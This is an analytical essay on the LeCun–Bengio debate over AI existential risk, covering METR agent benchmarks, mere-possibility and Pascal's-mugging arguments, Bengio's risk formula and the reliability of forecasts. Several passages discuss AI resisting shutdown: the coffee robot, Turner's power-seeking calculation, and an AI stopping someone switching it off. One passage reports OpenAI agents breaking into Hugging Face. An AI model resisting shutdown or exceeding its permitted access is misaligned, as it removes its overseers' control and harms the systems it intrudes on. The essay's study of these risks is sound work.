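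LeCun still recommends safeguards. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction when he spoke in Seoul on 12 October. LeCun said that developers can fine-tune large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets. Jets became safe through decades of testing and accident investigation, so the comparison is more encouraging about how safe AI might become than about how safe it is now.

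LeCun also argued in Seoul that AI progresses gradually in many fields, so no superpowered AI could suddenly appear and dominate humanity. This is the nearest he has come to answering Bengio's last comment, but Bengio had himself described a gradual increase in power, and his argument depends on whether people can keep up with it.

### Does autonomous AI exist now?

The best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of many tasks, then fit a curve showing how an AI agent's chance of success falls as that time increases. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that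 length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person several working days, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for two years, the length would grow about a hundredfold. This growth is gradual in LeCun's sense, since it involves no sudden leap, but lawmakers could easily take two years to pass a single law.

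A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR warns that it does not measure how long an AI can act on its own, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks involve software, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier work. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models came closer to METR's standard than those from a year earlier, however. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is slight evidence against relying on AI to judge moral objectives yet.

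The gap may be very large in everyday work. Faisal describes the investor Ramez Naam's analysis of internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real-world tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give roughly five and eleven hours. Faisal also notes that most of the human completion times in METR's new set are estimates.

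Even the lower figures describe systems that LeCun said did not exist in 2019. Today's agents work out how to reach a goal on real computers, outside games and simulations, although they are still trained largely in advance, as he described. He told the audience in Seoul that AI outside mathematics and software mostly reproduces what people already know, and that robots need an entirely new kind of system before they can do things they were never trained to do. He may be right about robots, but software is an important exception, because an agent that is good at it can already affect the world through computers. In 2019 LeCun asked for a hint of a design and a visible path towards autonomous AI, and both now exist. His remaining point about timing, that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, does not contradict Bengio, who was arguing about future systems.

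## Is "we cannot rule it out" a good reason for safety research?

LeCun gave reasons to think that dangerous AI was unlikely or far away, but none that showed it was impossible, so Bengio's first premise survived the debate. That matters less than it seems to, because nobody can rule out most disasters. For example, nobody can rule out that a new bus route will start a quarrel that leads to civil war, but city councils don't fund research on how to prevent that.

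### Mere possibility

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), a paper on nanotechnology, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of reasoning a mere possibility argument. Critics of nanotechnology feared self-replicating machines that might replace the human race. Nobody knew whether such machines were feasible, so risk analysts had no probabilities to work with. The critics therefore argued simply that A can lead to B and B would be bad, so nobody should do A. Enthusiasts argued in the same way that nanotechnology could cure major diseases, so people must develop it.

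Hansson mainly objects that anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action might lead to a social conflict and then to war, but so might every alternative, including doing nothing. A possibility that applies equally to every option gives no reason to choose one over another.

Hansson still accepts some arguments of this kind. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. The visitor has no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after many years of use. That warning is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

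The visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down, but stopping the drug research could lead to deaths. Bengio's 2019 call for more research on value alignment was closer to the first case. That research would take some money and talent, while a halt to AI development would mean giving up whatever medicines and other benefits AI might bring. "We cannot rule it out" can therefore be a good enough reason for the research without justifying a halt.

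Hansson proposes two tests for arguments of this kind. One is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and as important. A case for halting AI that rests on possibility alone fails this test, because advanced AI could also prevent a catastrophe, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic. Safety research might backfire too, by making people overconfident or by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach AI what people want, and it became an important step in making ChatGPT. This is a real objection to some projects, but funders can choose others, and it seems more plausible that studying the problem helps overall than that it does harm.

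The other test is whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the supposed cause. Hansson's example is the fear of a "nano divide" between people who have nanotechnology and people who don't. Any useful new technology could create such a gap, so this fear is not a special reason to avoid nanotechnology. Bengio's worry about greedy people gaining too much power is partly of this type, because weapons and surveillance technology can also concentrate power. Loss of control is more specific to AI, because an AI system, unlike a rocket, could work out that someone is about to switch it off and stop them.

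### Pascal's mugger

Critics also compare the fear of AI to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite, which outweighs any finite loss however small the chance of winning. They say people who fear AI make a similar mistake by focusing on how large the possible loss is, when its probability is too small to deserve attention.

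*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows with a short dialogue that the problem doesn't depend on infinity. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him the next day by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. On average the offer is worth 100 happy days, and Pascal would give up only one. He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

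The mugger can win because he can always name a bigger number. Bengio's argument is less exposed to this if only people alive today count. The loss is then at most about 8 billion deaths, and at odds of one in 10 quadrillion that is 0.0000008 expected deaths, too few to worry about. But if future generations count, the limit is far higher. With 10 quadrillion future people, the same odds give one expected death, and a larger population gives more. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) constructs a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it.

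Bengio answered the objection in a 2024 essay with two points. He wrote that the probability was not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He also wrote that the losses need not be infinite, because AI could do finite but unacceptable damage on the way to superintelligence. The second point is true but does not help much by itself, since the mugger's offer was finite too, so the reply depends on the 5% estimate. Bengio also wrote in the essay that the stakes would demand attention even if the danger had a low probability. That is reasonable if the probability is 1%, but not if it is one in 10 quadrillion.

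The 5% also leaves out the chance that research reduces the risk. Suppose 1,000 researchers together reduce it from 5% to 4.5%. On average, each of them has a one-in-200,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, which people don't usually regard as giving in to a mugger even though a single vote hardly ever decides an election. The comparison is fair if the researchers as a group have a decent chance of success, but people disagree about whether safety research can prevent a loss of control, while everyone agrees that votes decide elections.

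### What would make it a good reason?

The case for research is stronger when the danger has a plausible mechanism. Russell's coffee robot example shows step by step how a machine with a harmless goal could come to disable a human, and nobody has given a similar account of how the bus route leads to civil war. The example gives researchers something definite to study, though it doesn't establish how likely the danger is.

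Bengio made a related point in 2023 by distinguishing "unlikely" from "uncertain". An imaginary critic in his FAQ says extinction scenarios are so uncertain that people should basically ignore them. Bengio replied that when a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, we should work to clarify them. This argument supports research better than it supports any other response, because research can reveal whether the danger is real. A government that cannot tell whether a risk is 5% or one in a million has a good reason to fund research to find out. But it must first judge the scenario broadly plausible, and being unable to rule it out is not enough to show that.

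The more a precaution costs, the more plausible the scenario must be to justify it. In the earlier example, $1 billion of research cuts the risk of 8 billion deaths by a tenth. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly what US regulators assume, the research is worth funding whenever the risk is above one in 8 million. A halt to AI development that removed the risk completely but cost $10 trillion would be worth it only if the risk were above one in 8,000.

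Safety research is therefore justified at a probability of disaster a thousand times lower than a halt would require. The costs used here are invented, and counting the lives that AI might save would make a halt still harder to justify. But the calculation is also a problem for opponents of a halt, because anyone who believes in a 5% risk can hardly reject a halt on financial cost alone.

### Putting numbers into Bengio's formula

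In 2023, Bengio tried to go beyond the claim that catastrophe is merely possible by proposing a formula. It combines the chance that superhuman AI becomes affordable (PA), the chances that someone then gives it a catastrophic goal (PB) or makes it dangerously misaligned (PC), and the chance that existing defences hold (PD).

Suppose the four probabilities are 50%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The chance that nobody does either dangerous thing is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the chance that somebody does at least one of them is 0.28. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.14, and since the defences fail one time in ten, the final risk is 1.4%. Other guesses give very different answers:

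| PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 34% |

The last two results differ by a factor of more than 10,000. PD is especially hard to estimate because no defence has ever faced a superhuman AI. If two people both said that the defences would probably hold, but one meant 90% and the other 99%, their answers would differ tenfold.

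Bengio advised people who were unsure of the probabilities to average the result over a range of values, for example from a poll of experts. This can change the answer a great deal. For example, someone might accept the first three values in the top row and be 90% sure that the defences are excellent, with PD at 99.9%, but think there is a 10% chance that they work only half the time. Her best guess for the risk would be 0.014%, but her average would be about 0.7%, fifty times higher. Nearly all of that average comes from the possibility that she is wrong about the defences.

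This is the most persuasive form of the argument from uncertainty, because it explains why being unsure about the safeguards is a reason for concern. But the one-in-ten chance of being wrong was also a guess. If she put it at one in a thousand instead, her average would be 0.021%, not much above her best guess.

Bengio also noted that restricting access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost the same factor. In the top row, dividing both PB and PC by 1,000 reduces the risk from 1.4% to 0.0015%. Even perfect alignment research would leave the 0.5% from deliberate misuse. The formula therefore makes restricting access look much more effective than research, if the few people who keep access are no more reckless than everyone else.

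### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that such estimates are little more than guesses. A forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Astronomers have some of both for asteroid impacts, since they have seen thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Nobody has either for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters rely on their own judgment.

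Forecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts said 12% or more. The median for "superforecasters", people with very good records of predicting world events, was 0.38%.

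A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability. The first reports it, and the second does too but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of seeing the first score better. People could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for years without anyone being able to tell from their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this is happening, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become forecasters or to work on AI safety.

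This is a serious problem for the 5% figure, which seems to come from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the criticism that the researchers who answered the survey may differ from those who didn't. Bengio accepted that polls are not enough to drive policy, though he trusted them to some extent, as he would trust economists' combined long-term predictions. That comparison overrates the polls, because economists can eventually check their predictions against what happened.

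But if the estimates are unreliable, the true risk could be higher or lower than they suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments using them to justify restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models, to people who have good reason to disagree. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity. A research grant doesn't restrict anyone, so it needs much less justification.

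According to notes for the podcast Shared Hallucination, 78% of the 111 AI experts surveyed by Field (2025) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is close to Bengio's position in 2019, and experts can agree with it without estimating a probability. However, the sample is small, and being concerned could mean anything from reading an article to changing careers. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so most did not know the central idea of the 2019 debate, at least by that name.

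Alex Turner, who was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically in the summer of 2019, later called the debate "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have started from a fixed environment and stated what objectives they thought an AI might have. Then they could have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that an AI will learn to seek it.

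Suppose a robot can end up in one of four situations, one of which is being switched off, and each is equally likely to be the one its objective ranks highest. There is then a 75% chance that avoiding shutdown is the best policy. With 100 possible situations, the chance is 99%. This calculation is more informative than the example of a single coffee robot, but engineers don't choose objectives at random, so the figure for real machines could be very different. Turner's criticism also applies to Bengio, who asked whether people could be sure of handling misalignment and hardly discussed how likely they were to fail. But Turner was doing the kind of research that Bengio thought was worth starting.

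### Is it a distraction?

Money and attention spent on a distant danger might do more good elsewhere. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador wrote that focusing on killer robots was a distraction from much more serious issues. Bengio replied in 2023 that people don't ignore future sea level rises just because climate change is already causing droughts. He also thought that regulation, audits and testing would help with both present and future harms.

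In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at critics' arguments, including the claims that talk of extinction encourages investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and turns politicians' attention to the distant future. They found little support for these claims. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and noted that California's governor had signed bills on current problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. But they accepted that there could be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased training data may be a priority for people worried about today's AI but do little to reduce existential risk.

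Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and, as Goldman reports, funds Bengio's LawZero. A more important limitation is that the evidence is mostly about public attention and laws, where interest in one problem can increase interest in another. Researchers' time is more limited, since a year spent studying superintelligence can't also be spent studying biased hiring software. That makes it worth asking how much safety research is enough, but it's a poor reason to do none.

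### "Losing control"

In 2019, Bengio found it hard to deny that AI might one day defeat people's attempts to control it. By September 2026, he was talking about losing control in the present tense. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports him saying there was a reason that companies were saying "this is going too fast, that we're losing control". The headline overstates his remark, which explained the companies' alarm, but he evidently shared it, since he added that people like him had expected this for a long time. OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Bengio called for treaties and institutions to govern AI, like those for nuclear weapons. He sounded no calmer in November, judging by the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua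 Bengio says* (2026).

Yet in January he had told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do it in a reasonable number of years. This is consistent with his warnings, because companies might build something dangerous before the remedy is ready, or ignore it once it works. The day after he spoke to AFP, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (about US$216 million) to develop the remedy.

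AI agents have already done harm that nobody intended, so Bengio no longer needs the argument from uncertainty to show that they can, but he still needs it for human extinction. In the AFP interview that RTL Today published, he called the destruction of humanity an extreme outcome. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, but in April 2026 he declined to give a new figure for lack of data. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in make the danger more plausible, but they do not show how likely it is.

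His optimism also affects the case for research. In 2019 he said only that researchers had tools that might lead to a solution. If he is right about Scientist AI, research is more likely to succeed, so it is worth funding at lower odds of catastrophe than before. Treaties that limit what companies may build would cost far more, so to justify them he has to persuade governments that the danger is likely enough to warrant them.
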